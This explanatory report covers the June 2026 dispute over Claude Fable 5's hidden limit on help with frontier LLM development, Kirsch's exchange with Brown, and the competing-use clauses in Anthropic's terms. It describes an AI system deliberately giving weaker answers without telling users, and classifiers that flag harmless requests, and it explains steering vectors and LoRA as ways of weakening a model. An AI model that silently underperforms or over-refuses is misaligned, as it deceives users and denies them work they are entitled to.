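# Andreas Kirsch and the June 2026 dispute over using Claude to build open AI models

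## What happened between 9 and 11 June 2026?

In June 2026 a large part of the AI research community fell out with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, over the use of Claude to build other AI models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It disclosed deep in the accompanying documentation that the model would deliberately give weaker help to people working on the most advanced language models, without telling them. Researchers who build openly available models were among the angriest critics. About a day and a half later Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible.

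Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains open models, criticized a clause in Anthropic's terms for treating capability research and alignment research as inseparable. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote a short reply saying, in effect, that the terms already forbade the use in dispute. The clause was older than Fable 5, and Anthropic kept it. Anthropic's only concession was to make a secret technical safeguard visible. The common short version of the story wrongly says that Kirsch made Brown's argument, that the clause was new, and that Anthropic then repealed it.

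### The models and the vocabulary

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that defend critical software, under a programme named Project Glasswing. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had a public version ready. It launched two products on the same day: Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners only, and Claude Fable 5, for everyone. Both are the same model with the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model answers, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards.

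Both are closed models. Customers send requests through an app or an API (the interface by which other software reaches the model), and the weights stay on servers that the customers do not control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Google released one, DiffusionGemma, on 10 June, during the dispute. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his weblog that it came under the permissive Apache 2 licence. Strictly, "open-source" means that the training code and data are published as well, but many people use the two terms interchangeably.

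Fable 5's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that decide whether a request falls in a restricted category. If a classifier flags a question about hacking, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would flag some harmless requests, but it put the share of affected sessions below 5%. On 10 June the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

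The short version of this story mixes up two kinds of document. One is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It grew out of the "model card", a 2018 idea for summarising the important facts about much simpler models. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. On launch day, a reader of the programmers' forum Hacker News complained that such a card used to fill a page or two. The thread survives on the mirror site frontpage.

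Terms of service, by contrast, are the contract a customer accepts by using the product. Anthropic's terms contain a competing-use clause, which forbids customers to use Claude to develop competing products or models. A company enforces such a clause by closing an account or going to court, usually after the work has been done, whereas a safeguard acts on the request itself. In June, Anthropic changed the safeguard without changing the terms.

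Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, for example by finding a faster way to train them. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems behave as intended, for example by developing a test for whether a model deceives its users. Brown's argument was about how far anyone can restrict capability research without also restricting alignment research.

### The release and the paragraph on page 13

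Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the release in Fortune at 1:00 pm Eastern time, which was 10:00 am at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. The company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier, as Goldman (2026) mentioned at the top of her report on the protest, *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*.

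In the launch post, Anthropic listed three areas that the new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The company promised to tell users about every fallback in these areas. The list did not include AI development. In an interview with Fortune that day, Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, acknowledged that the safeguards would at first block some benign requests. Goldman reported that she did not specifically address a possible backlash over the research restrictions.

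The missing area was on page 13 of the system card. Anthropic called it "frontier LLM development", LLM being short for large language model, and gave three examples:

- building pretraining pipelines, the software for the first and largest stage of training;
- building distributed training infrastructure, which spreads the training of one model over many chips;
- designing chips for machine learning.

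Fable 5 would still answer requests of this sort, but less well, and Anthropic said the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In the same passage, it wrote that using Claude to develop competing models "already violates our Terms of Service". The safeguards were therefore new enforcement of what Anthropic described as an existing prohibition.

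Less than two hours after the Hacker News thread about the card opened, one reader had pasted in the whole passage. The same reader admitted to having misjudged the existing ban, thinking it covered little besides distillation. At 5:37 pm Pacific time, Willison published a long excerpt and credited a post by Jonathon Ready for pointing it out. Willison believed that Anthropic had never before announced a silent intervention of this kind.

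Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who had most recently led work at the non-profit research institute AI2, also wrote his protest on launch day. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he called the model the smartest available to the general public and accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to openly filter questions on hacking and biology. He objected to the paragraph on page 13 and asked why there was no classifier to downgrade requests about AI research. Anthropic adopted something close to this the following night.

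Some early coverage may have encouraged the belief that there was a new clause. Latent Space's round-up of launch-day reactions, *Anthropic Claude Fable 5*, included the words "Controversial Terms" in its headline. The two changes it described under that heading were the hidden limit and a rule that Anthropic would keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. Neither amended the competing-use clause.

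### The protest and the reversal

By Wednesday 10 June, the hidden limit dominated technical discussion on X (formerly Twitter), according to the daily digest AINews (2026). The critics it cited included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing open models. Several others objected more narrowly that if Anthropic wanted to restrict this work, it should refuse openly or hand the request to a weaker model.

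Goldman published her report at 1:43 pm Eastern. Besides Lambert, she quoted three people who come from quite different places:

- Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and a former White House adviser on science and technology policy;
- Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group fast.ai;
- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to develop an AI scientist.

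She also found prominent people who were not outraged. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, praised the model and did not discuss the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla who had joined Anthropic in May, called the release exciting but thought the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Anthropic had not answered Goldman's request for comment when the story appeared. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that day, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for stronger public oversight of advanced AI. AINews remarked on the awkward timing.

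That evening, Anthropic told Maxwell Zeff of Wired in a statement that it would make the safeguards visible. Willison (2026) linked to Zeff's story at 8:45 pm Pacific in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. At 10:56 pm, ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers on X, posted the details with an apology. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wrote that he would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

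Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June in California, when it was already 11 June almost everywhere else, which explains most of the disagreement over dates. Understanding AI correctly put the reversal late on Wednesday evening, 10 June, and *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) correctly reported it in Engadget on the morning of 11 June.

| Event | Pacific time | Eastern time | UTC |
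|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan reports the release | 9 June, 10:00 am | 9 June, 1:00 pm | 9 June, 17:00 |
| Willison quotes the paragraph | 9 June, 5:37 pm | 9 June, 8:37 pm | 10 June, 00:37 |
| Goldman reports the protest | 10 June, 10:43 am | 10 June, 1:43 pm | 10 June, 17:43 |
| Willison links to Wired's story | 10 June, 8:45 pm | 10 June, 11:45 pm | 11 June, 03:45 |
| ClaudeDevs posts the details | 10 June, 10:56 pm | 11 June, 1:56 am | 11 June, 05:56 |
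| Dent reports the reversal | 11 June, 2:00 am | 11 June, 5:00 am | 11 June, 09:00 |

Willison's page for 11 June 2026 is stamped 3:45 am, with no time zone. His weblog appears to use UTC, because a post he was still writing at 9:01 pm Eastern on 12 June is dated 13 June. The time of the ClaudeDevs post comes from its ID number, which on X encodes when a post was made.

Goldman later rewrote her Fortune story to include the reversal, but the new version, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), still has the original timestamp of 1:43 pm on 10 June. Anthropic had not yet replied to her at that time, so readers who rely on the timestamp will place the reversal too early.

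### The revised card and the days after

On 11 June Anthropic replaced the system card. The cover of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is still dated 9 June, but a changelog on the second page records that the company had changed the safeguards for frontier LLM development and rewritten the passages about them. In the new text, the classifiers trigger a fallback to an Opus model. The three examples of restricted work are unchanged, as is the sentence stating that using Claude to develop competing models already violates the terms. The paragraph that caused the protest is gone from the card, but it can still be read in quotations by Willison, Lambert and Hacker News readers from the first day.

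On 11 June, Lambert added a note to his essay. He credited Anthropic for a quick change that addressed one of his main concerns, but he did not think it repaired the trust the company had broken.

Soon after the new arrangement began, both models went offline for a different reason. At 5:21 pm Eastern on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it complied by cutting off every customer. Anthropic said it understood that the government was concerned about a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, in a statement quoted at length in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Willison lost access at 6:59 pm Pacific, less than two days after the ClaudeDevs announcement. Anthropic later restored both models.

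## What did Andreas Kirsch say, and what was attributed to him?

Kirsch's part in the protest over Fable 5 consisted of two posts on X, both in a thread Will Brown had started. He wrote the first at 3:17 am Pacific time on 10 June, which was late morning in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters. The protest had begun the day before, and Anthropic had not yet reversed the policy. Kirsch posts in a personal capacity, not on behalf of Google DeepMind.

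### The exchange with Will Brown

Brown posted between the release on the morning of 9 June and Kirsch's reply. He wrote that Fable 5 was the first public model he was explicitly barred from using for his work. He also wrote that "capability and alignment research are coupled", which supports the wider objection that a company restricting one kind of research also restricts the other.

Kirsch responded to the complaint but did not address the general claim. He wrote that, going by the system card, the terms already forbade this use and Brown had gone ahead anyway.

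Willison (2026) had quoted the relevant paragraph, on page 13, more than nine hours earlier in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In that paragraph, Anthropic also explained why it wanted a technical safeguard on top of its terms, writing that such enforcement "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". An unenforced ban holds back only the people who comply, which gives an advantage to those who ignore it. In his reply, Kirsch put Brown among those who ignore it.

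If Anthropic described its own terms correctly, the same rule already applied to earlier Claude models, so Fable 5 was not the first model Brown was barred from using. That would weaken his complaint. The version of the terms for individual users, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), had been in force since 8 October 2025, eight months before the dispute. But Kirsch cited Anthropic's description of the terms, not the terms themselves, and whether they cover work like Brown's depends on their wording.

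The word "explicitly" also makes Brown's claim easier to defend. Before 9 June, a researcher in his position had to judge whether a general ban on competing models covered his project, and Claude helped him either way. Now Anthropic had named the kinds of work it meant, and Fable 5 would limit its help with them. Brown was probably wrong that the prohibition was new, but he was right that it had begun to have an effect.

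Kirsch said that Brown had gone ahead anyway, but Anthropic wrote nothing about Brown in the card. Kirsch presumably inferred it from Brown's complaint, since someone who is annoyed at being barred from one model for the first time has probably been using the others.

Kirsch posted in the thread again at 4:27 am Pacific, 70 minutes after his first post. That time comes from the second post's status number, 2064670823747625367. The available copies of the thread do not include the post's text.

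### How Kirsch ended up in the headline

At the time of capture, Kirsch's reply had 198 views, while Brown's post had about 52,100 views and 1,500 likes. Even if the counts have risen since, it is very unlikely that Kirsch's reply moved Anthropic to do anything. Goldman's report on the protest didn't bring his words to a larger audience either, since it quoted four critics of the policy but not him.

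More readers saw Kirsch's name when Digg, a news aggregator, published a machine-written summary of the exchange. The summary named Kirsch in its headline and presented Brown's argument as a description of Anthropic's policy.

It is not known why the software picked Kirsch, but it may be because he works for a much better-known company than Brown does. Readers who see one name in a headline about a protest will naturally assume that person is the protester. Because Kirsch's employer competes with Anthropic, they may also mistake the story for a quarrel between two companies.

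The change to Brown's argument did more harm. Brown argued that capability and alignment research are in fact coupled, and used this against the restriction. Digg instead attributed this claim to the policy, so that Anthropic appears to treat the two as inseparable and the critic appears to want them kept apart. That is close to the reverse of what Brown wrote. It also misdescribes Anthropic, which had singled out frontier LLM development on the assumption that it could limit this work and leave most other research alone. The mistake is understandable, since a restriction that affects both kinds of research does, loosely speaking, treat them as one.

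The popular story that the clause was new would be inaccurate even if Brown were the critic. Casting Kirsch as the critic makes it absurd, because his only point about the prohibition was that it already existed.

### What else Kirsch argued that month

Kirsch was well placed to understand both halves of the argument. According to his former Oxford research group's profile of him (OATML, *Andreas Kirsch*), he comes from Romania, grew up in southern Germany and studied computer science and mathematics in Munich. He worked as a software engineer for Google and YouTube in Zurich and as a research engineer at DeepMind in London, then did a doctorate at Oxford under Yarin Gal from 2018 to 2023. The profile lists his interests as Bayesian deep learning, which uses neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty, and AI ethics and safety.

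He has also worked on pretraining, one of the areas Anthropic restricted. ML Anthology's *Kirsch, Andreas* lists 16 publications, including a 2024 paper on CoLoR-Filter, a method for selecting pretraining data for language models.

On 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, Kirsch urged strong researchers to join Anthropic, an unusual recommendation from an employee of a rival. He reasoned that the race between AI developers eases when the best-governed company is ahead.

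The usual argument for this view is that when several companies are level, each fears that a month of extra safety testing will hand the lead to another, so all are tempted to cut the testing short. A company that is well ahead can do the extra testing and still keep its lead. Some company will probably lead anyway, so it should be the one whose internal rules make it most likely to use the time well. Researchers can help bring this about by choosing where they work.

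The argument depends on how the other companies respond. A wider gap might persuade them to give up the race, but it might equally frighten them into competing harder and skipping more testing. The argument also requires the leader to stay well governed once it is ahead, when the commercial and political pressure on it will be greatest. Kirsch's own employer gave him an example of how such governance can fail.

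On 19 June Kirsch voiced worry about governance at Google DeepMind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised his case around the end of the month in *The Once And Future Fable #5* (2026). DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had relied on a strong safety culture and on leaders whom the staff could trust, instead of formal governance. In Kirsch's view this approach failed when tested. The company signed a contract with the Pentagon, although about 600 employees had signed a letter asking it not to give in. Mowshowitz described the contract's wording as so loose that the Pentagon could do whatever it wanted.

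Mowshowitz concluded that employees matter only if they are prepared to strike or quit. He said this was why Kirsch and the British tech workers' union UTAW, part of the Communication Workers Union, were campaigning for union recognition.

This fits what Kirsch had written on 8 June better than it may seem. He had recommended Anthropic as the best-governed company, not for its nice people or good intentions, and had complained that DeepMind relied on goodwill instead of governance. By the same standard, the hidden limit could count against Anthropic as a failure of governance. It could also be seen as a mistake that Anthropic handled roughly as one would hope a well-governed company would, since it disclosed the limit itself and quickly made it visible. It is unclear from Kirsch's reply to Brown which view he took.

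He also said on 10 June that open models would soon match Mythos. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for a single leader, since a lead will not ease the race for long if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. It also raises a doubt about the restriction, because withholding Claude's help from the people who build open models would gain Anthropic little time if those models were about to catch up anyway.

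### A joke, a correction or a criticism?

In his reply to Brown, Kirsch may have been joking at Brown's expense, correcting him, or criticising Anthropic.

There is little evidence that Kirsch meant his reply as a criticism of Anthropic, as the popular story assumes. He cited the system card as his authority and did not dispute it. He faulted Brown for breaking the rule, not Anthropic for writing it. Two days earlier, he had been directing researchers to Anthropic. Someone who wants the best-governed company to stay ahead also has some reason to like a rule that stops competitors from using its model to catch up.

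Kirsch's remarks could still be read as sarcastic, but the reader would have to assume an attitude he did not express. Pointing out that Brown had ignored the ban without consequence could be a way of mocking a ban that had never stopped anyone, and the remark about open models would fit that tone.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point as Kirsch, but in Anthropic's favour. Its writer knew many people at Anthropic and wanted to find the best case for the policy before "ripping it apart". The first justification in the essay is that Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing products, and that such a prohibition seems difficult to enforce. Kirsch's reply may not use the point in the company's favour, but it would be an unnatural way to begin an attack on the company.

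The form of the reply suggests that Kirsch was joking. It is a single short remark pointing out that Brown had admitted to a breach of contract in the middle of a complaint, and it is difficult to believe that Kirsch was seriously reporting him for an offence. But the joke depends on a factual point. Brown had written "first", which was wrong on Anthropic's account of its terms.

The evidence therefore suggests that Kirsch's first reply was a correction, probably a teasing one. This judgement rests on the tone of one short post, and the second post could overturn it. If Kirsch went on at 4:27 am to say that the ban was foolish, or that Brown was right about the coupling, there would be more reason to call him a critic. Even then, Brown would have made the argument first, and to a far larger audience. The 70-minute gap between the posts is weak evidence that Kirsch's second post answered somebody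 rather than continued his first, since people who split a remark over two posts usually send them together.

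## What do Anthropic's terms forbid, and were they changed?

Kirsch took the prohibition from a one-sentence summary of Anthropic's contract in the system card. The contract supports him on the main point. Anthropic has forbidden customers to build competing models with Claude since at least February 2024, and it neither tightened nor withdrew the clause in June 2026. It is much less clear what else the clause forbids. Anthropic has two versions of it, and the one for individuals could cover almost any machine learning work.

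### The wording of the two contracts

Which of Anthropic's terms apply depends on the customer's plan. The consumer terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, and the commercial terms cover the API and the Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, falls under whichever terms cover the account. A researcher with a personal Max subscription and a colleague with a company API key may therefore be doing the same work under different rules.

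Anthropic's consumer terms forbid individuals to use Claude to build anything that competes with Anthropic's own "Services". After the word "including", the clause mentions the development and training of "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". The same clause also bans reselling Claude.

Anthropic does not define "compete", but it defines "Services" as Claude.ai, Claude Pro and its other products for individuals, so a general-purpose chatbot competes on any sensible reading. A free model can compete too, because someone who can download a good enough model for nothing has less reason to pay for Claude. Neither contract mentions open-source or open-weight models, so a start-up that publishes its weights is in the same position as one that keeps them secret.

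The words about machine learning are harder to interpret. They may only give an example of a competing product, in which case the ban does not cover a model that doesn't compete with Claude. On a broader reading, Anthropic counts every machine learning model as a competing product, even a student's spam filter.

The narrow reading seems better to most readers, since "including" normally introduces examples of what came before it. California law governs the consumer terms, and a California court that cannot otherwise resolve an ambiguity interprets it against the party that caused it, which here is Anthropic. But the broad reading also has some support. Reselling Claude is not a way of developing a product, so not everything listed after "including" is an example of what came before it. And if Anthropic had meant only competing models, it could have said so, as it did in its other contract.

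*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, whose writer first read the consumer terms while preparing the essay, calls the clause "absurdly broad" because Anthropic could use it to restrict any kind of AI research. That fairly describes the wording, though a court would probably enforce the clause more narrowly. Few customers will ever get as far as a court.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are clearer than the consumer version. A customer may not use Claude to "build a competing product or service", which includes using it to "train competing AI models". The word "competing" before "AI models" removes most of the ambiguity. Unlike the consumer version, the clause also makes an exception for anything Anthropic has expressly approved.

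The commercial terms state near the end that "including" does not limit what comes before it, so a customer can break the ban by building a competing product without training any model. They also state that neither side counts as the drafter, which removes the rule that would otherwise resolve ambiguities against Anthropic. Even so, a company with an API key has clearer permission to train a small, harmless model than a student on a Pro plan does. It seems unlikely that Anthropic intended this.

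The terms bind only people who accept them. A company that downloads a finished open-weight model does not break Anthropic's terms just because the model's developers used Claude. But under the two contracts, an individual may not help another person use Claude for a forbidden purpose, and a commercial customer may not support a third party's attempt to do so. Lending an account to an engineer at a rival laboratory would count as helping. Publishing code that the laboratory later uses probably would not, because the publisher has not helped anyone there use Claude.

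### How Anthropic interprets the clause

Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, which was online by 14 June 2026, gives customers guidance close to the narrow reading. Customers may use Claude's answers ("Outputs") to train models that do not compete with Anthropic's own, such as tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation or search, but not to train general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation.

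The same article also contains a much broader rule. Near the top, Anthropic prohibits customers from using its services "to train or develop AI models without our written permission", with no mention of competition. Further down, it lists "Using Outputs as training targets for models" among the prohibited uses. A training target is the answer that a model learns to reproduce. If someone has Claude label 10,000 product reviews as positive or negative and then trains a sentiment classifier on the labels, the labels are training targets. The article therefore forbids this, although it also expressly permits sentiment analysis tools. Anthropic presumably had in mind models that learn to imitate Claude's answers in general.

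Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement the commercial contract, also suggest that the ban covers more than competing models. They state that using Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, in which a customer trains an existing model further on its own data, does not violate "the prohibition on training in the Agreement". A customer who pays Anthropic to customise Claude seems unlikely to be competing with it, so a ban limited to competing models would hardly need this exception. Anthropic's lawyers may have just been careful, or the company may see the clause as a general ban on training with some permitted uses.

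Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which is part of both contracts, separately forbids using outputs to train an AI model "without prior authorization", whether or not the model competes. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' legal documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026, so that version's exact wording is not evidence of what applied in June. A customer who trains a sentiment classifier today could reasonably treat the help article as the authorisation.

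### Five cases

The table shows how both contracts and Anthropic's guidance apply to five kinds of work. The verdicts are interpretations of the wording, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| Work done with Claude | Consumer terms | Commercial terms |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general chatbot on Claude's answers | Clearly barred | Clearly barred without Anthropic's approval |
| Writing the pretraining pipeline for a general-purpose open-weight model | Clearly barred | Clearly barred without Anthropic's approval |
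| A university interpretability study | Arguable if the study trains any model, otherwise clearly allowed | Clearly allowed |
| Building a test set for language models | Clearly allowed for comparing finished models, arguable for guiding the training of a competitor | The same |
| Training a small classifier for a shop | Arguable on the wording, but allowed by Anthropic's guidance | Clearly allowed |

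Training a chatbot on Claude's answers is the easiest case, because the clause, the help article and the Usage Policy all forbid it.

The pretraining pipeline is different because none of Claude's answers enter the training data. Claude writes software that trains the model on text from elsewhere. But both versions of the clause cover what a customer builds with Claude as well as what the customer does with its answers. A pipeline's only purpose is to train a model, so writing one is part of developing that model. If the model is a general-purpose one that people could use instead of Claude, both contracts bar the work. A pipeline for a tiny model that students train in a course would be allowed under the commercial terms and arguable under the consumer terms.

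This second case is the closest to Will Brown's complaint. Brown's company, Prime Intellect, trains open models, and if he was using Claude to help develop general-purpose ones, he needed Anthropic's approval long before Fable 5 came out. Kirsch was right about the rule. But Brown may not have broken the contract, because his job may also include work the clause does not cover, and Anthropic could have given his company permission.

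Interpretability research examines the inside of a trained model to learn how it produces its answers. Suppose a doctoral student has Claude write code that records what happens inside an existing open-weight model as it answers questions. Neither contract forbids this, because the student is studying a model rather than developing one. But interpretability researchers often train small auxiliary models, such as a classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether it is about to give a false answer. Training that classifier would breach the consumer terms on the broad reading. Neither contract has an exception for universities or safety research.

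Suppose Claude writes a test set of 500 chemistry exam questions, and a researcher uses it to compare models already on the market. The researcher has developed a set of questions, which is neither a model nor a rival to Claude. It is less clear that the terms allow this if a laboratory runs the test every night to decide how to train its next chatbot, because the test is then a tool for developing a competitor. If the laboratory uses the scores as the reward signal in training, the terms probably forbid it.

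The shop wants software that sorts customers' emails into complaints, returns and praise. The help article explicitly permits content categorisation systems. If Claude writes the code but the shop trains the classifier on emails sorted by its own staff, the shop also avoids using Claude's outputs as training data. Only the broad reading of the consumer terms would forbid this, and if Anthropic tried to enforce that reading, the shop could cite Anthropic's guidance.

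Anthropic describes its limits on training with outputs as standard practice in the industry. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use forbade using its models' output to develop competing models, and the Gemini API terms of Google, Kirsch's employer, forbade using the service to do so. Google's ban may be why Kirsch did not find Anthropic's remarkable.

### Did any clause change in June 2026?

The consumer clause is almost as old as Anthropic's paid subscriptions. The version that took effect on 3 February 2024 already forbade individuals to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning" models. By October 2025, Anthropic had added only the words about reselling.

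The commercial clause has a similar history. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), in force from 1 May of that year, contain the same ban on building competing products and training competing models, again without the words about reselling. By July 2025, those words were in the copy on the website of Carahsoft, which sells software to American government agencies. According to ConductAtlas, that version took effect on 17 June 2025. The clause still read the same way in November 2026.

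The best evidence of the terms during the dispute is the LessWrong essay, which quoted the whole consumer clause on 10 June, at the height of the protest and before Anthropic reversed its decision. On 25 June, two weeks after the reversal, the terms on Anthropic's website contained the same clause, word for word, and were still dated 8 October 2025. The revised system card also still mentions the ban.

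The commercial terms give another reason to doubt that a clause was introduced and repealed within two days. Anthropic can update those terms at any time, but an update takes effect only 30 days after Anthropic posts it or notifies the customer, unless a change in the law requires it sooner. A clause posted on 9 June would not have bound existing customers until July. Anthropic could have withdrawn a proposed clause within two days, but the clause would not yet have been in force.

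Anthropic did not need new terms to introduce the safeguard either, because its consumer terms allow it to modify its services at any time without notice. Customers may not have expected this to include deliberately worse answers.

The 30-day retention rule that came with Fable 5 is probably based on the "Covered Models" section of the supplementary terms, which is unrelated to competition. In that section, Anthropic now reserves the right to keep and review customers' data from certain models, even for customers it had promised not to retain any.

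### A contract term and a technical block

A ban in a contract depends on the purpose of the work, which a classifier can only infer from the requests. Suppose two people ask Claude for the same code to spread a training run over 64 chips, one for a start-up that is building a rival chatbot and the other for a university course. Only the start-up is in breach of the commercial terms, but a classifier may well flag both requests or neither. A competitor could also avoid being flagged by dividing its project into small, innocent-looking requests, but it would still be in breach.

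This is why a block is weak evidence that a customer has done anything wrong. Anthropic's current Usage Policy says that encountering one "does not by itself indicate a violation". But the policy also forbids users from intentionally bypassing Anthropic's guardrails without authorisation. A doctoral student whose interpretability work is permissible may therefore break the rules by tricking Claude into helping after a classifier wrongly blocks the work. So a block can narrow what a customer may do even if the competing-use clause doesn't change.

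To enforce the clause, Anthropic may suspend or close an individual's account without notice if it believes the person has broken the terms, and it owes no refund for the subscription. Individuals also agree that an injunction, a court order to stop, is the best remedy for a breach of the restrictions on use, and they give up the right to demand that Anthropic prove actual damage first.

Commercial customers get somewhat better protection. Anthropic may suspend them only if it reasonably believes they are breaking the restrictions or another listed ground applies, and it must make reasonable efforts to notify them. It must give a customer 30 days' notice and a chance to fix a material breach before ending the contract over it. Disputes that the two sides cannot settle informally go to arbitration, although either side may still seek an injunction.

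Both contracts also provide that Anthropic does not lose its rights by failing to enforce them. A customer in Brown's position therefore has little protection under the contract, even if Claude has helped with such work for years without complaint and the customer naturally concluded that Anthropic did not mind.

### Free access for open-source maintainers

Anthropic also gives some open-source developers free access to Claude, which might seem at odds with the ban. The programme predates the dispute, so it was not a concession to the critics. *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026) described it on 27 February, when Anthropic was offering six months of its $200-a-month plan to up to 10,000 people. The offer was mainly for leading maintainers of a public project with at least 5,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, or a million monthly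 downloads from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Others could apply if they maintained something that "the ecosystem quietly depends on".

Anthropic has since broadened the listed criteria. The free plan is now Claude Ultra. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Program*, maintainers can be considered if, for example, 500 other code repositories depend on their packages. People who work on the Linux kernel or the programming language Rust can apply as core contributors.

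None of this relaxes the competing-use clause. Anthropic states in its *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* that its ordinary terms and usage policy "continue to apply". The subscription is for one person's own use, so a maintainer cannot share it with a project team or a company. Anthropic may cancel it if the maintainer breaks the ordinary terms, and may consider past violations when reviewing applications.

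A maintainer can therefore use the free plan to fix bugs in a database library or review contributions to a web framework, but not to build a general-purpose open-weight chatbot, even if its licence would meet the programme's requirements.

Maintainers of software for training neural networks are in a more awkward position. A popular training library could easily have enough users for its maintainers to qualify, and some of those users will be building competitors to Claude. On the narrow reading of the clause, maintainers may use Claude to improve the library, because the library is no substitute for Claude. On the broad reading, much of that work is forbidden, since the clause mentions machine learning "algorithms" as well as models. The programme's terms do not settle which reading applies, but applicants must describe how they plan to use the subscription, so it could be embarrassing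 for Anthropic to accept such a maintainer and then object to the work.

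## How did the hidden limit work, and which research did it reach?

Customers who broke the competing-use clause with earlier Claude models still got Claude's full help, unless Anthropic noticed and closed their accounts. Anthropic intended Fable 5 itself to limit its help with frontier LLM development, without telling the user.

### From the request to the weakened answer

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 for code to spread the training of a large language model over 10,000 chips. Anthropic's software first has to recognise this as restricted work. Anthropic did not explain how the software did this for AI development, but it described the equivalent check for cybersecurity. A probe, which monitors the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model checks it and uses the probe's result to help determine whether to block it. The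 hidden limit may have used something similar.

According to the original passage, which Willison quoted at length, Fable 5 would then keep answering requests itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective through "methods such as" prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. In Fortune, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) wrongly reported that the first version silently sent such requests to a less capable model. That would have been simpler, and the engineer would at least have received that model's best work.

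The engineer would still get an answer. Anthropic wrote that it expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the lost effectiveness, and that Claude would "still respond helpfully", according to the end of the passage, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. So the code would probably run, but it might use the chips less efficiently than the best code Fable 5 could write. Anthropic did not say that the model would plant bugs, which some critics feared. But an engineer who receives slow code cannot easily tell whether the model could have done better.

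### Three ways to weaken a model

Prompt modification is the simplest method. A language model responds to all the text it receives, which usually includes instructions from the company as well as the user's question. Anthropic can add an instruction or rewrite the question before the model reads it. For example, it might add an instruction to explain general principles and leave out implementation details. This takes few resources and is quick to change, but the model may follow the instruction unevenly or mention it in the answer.

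A steering vector acts inside the model. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Some features of the text, such as its tone or subject, roughly correspond to directions in these numbers. To find such a direction, researchers can run the model on many prompts that have the feature and many that lack it, then subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. The result is a vector, *v*. While the model is answering a question, they add a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* of one layer:

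*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. If α is too far from zero in either direction, the answer turns into nonsense. If Anthropic found a direction for expert detail about training language models, it could reduce that detail in the model's answers. Anthropic had already used steering in its safety tests of Mythos 5 to suppress the model's awareness of graders.

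Ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, adjusts all the weights, which is expensive and produces a second full-size model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The best-known version, LoRA, replaces a table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 160,000 numbers, or 0.16% as many. Anthropic could use mediocre answers to questions about frontier LLM development to train such an add-on, and switch it on only for flagged requests. An add-on can teach the model a pattern of behaviour that is hard to produce with one added instruction or one direction, but it may also worsen answers that nobody meant to change.

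The words "such as" leave it open whether Anthropic used all three methods, only one of them, or something else as well.

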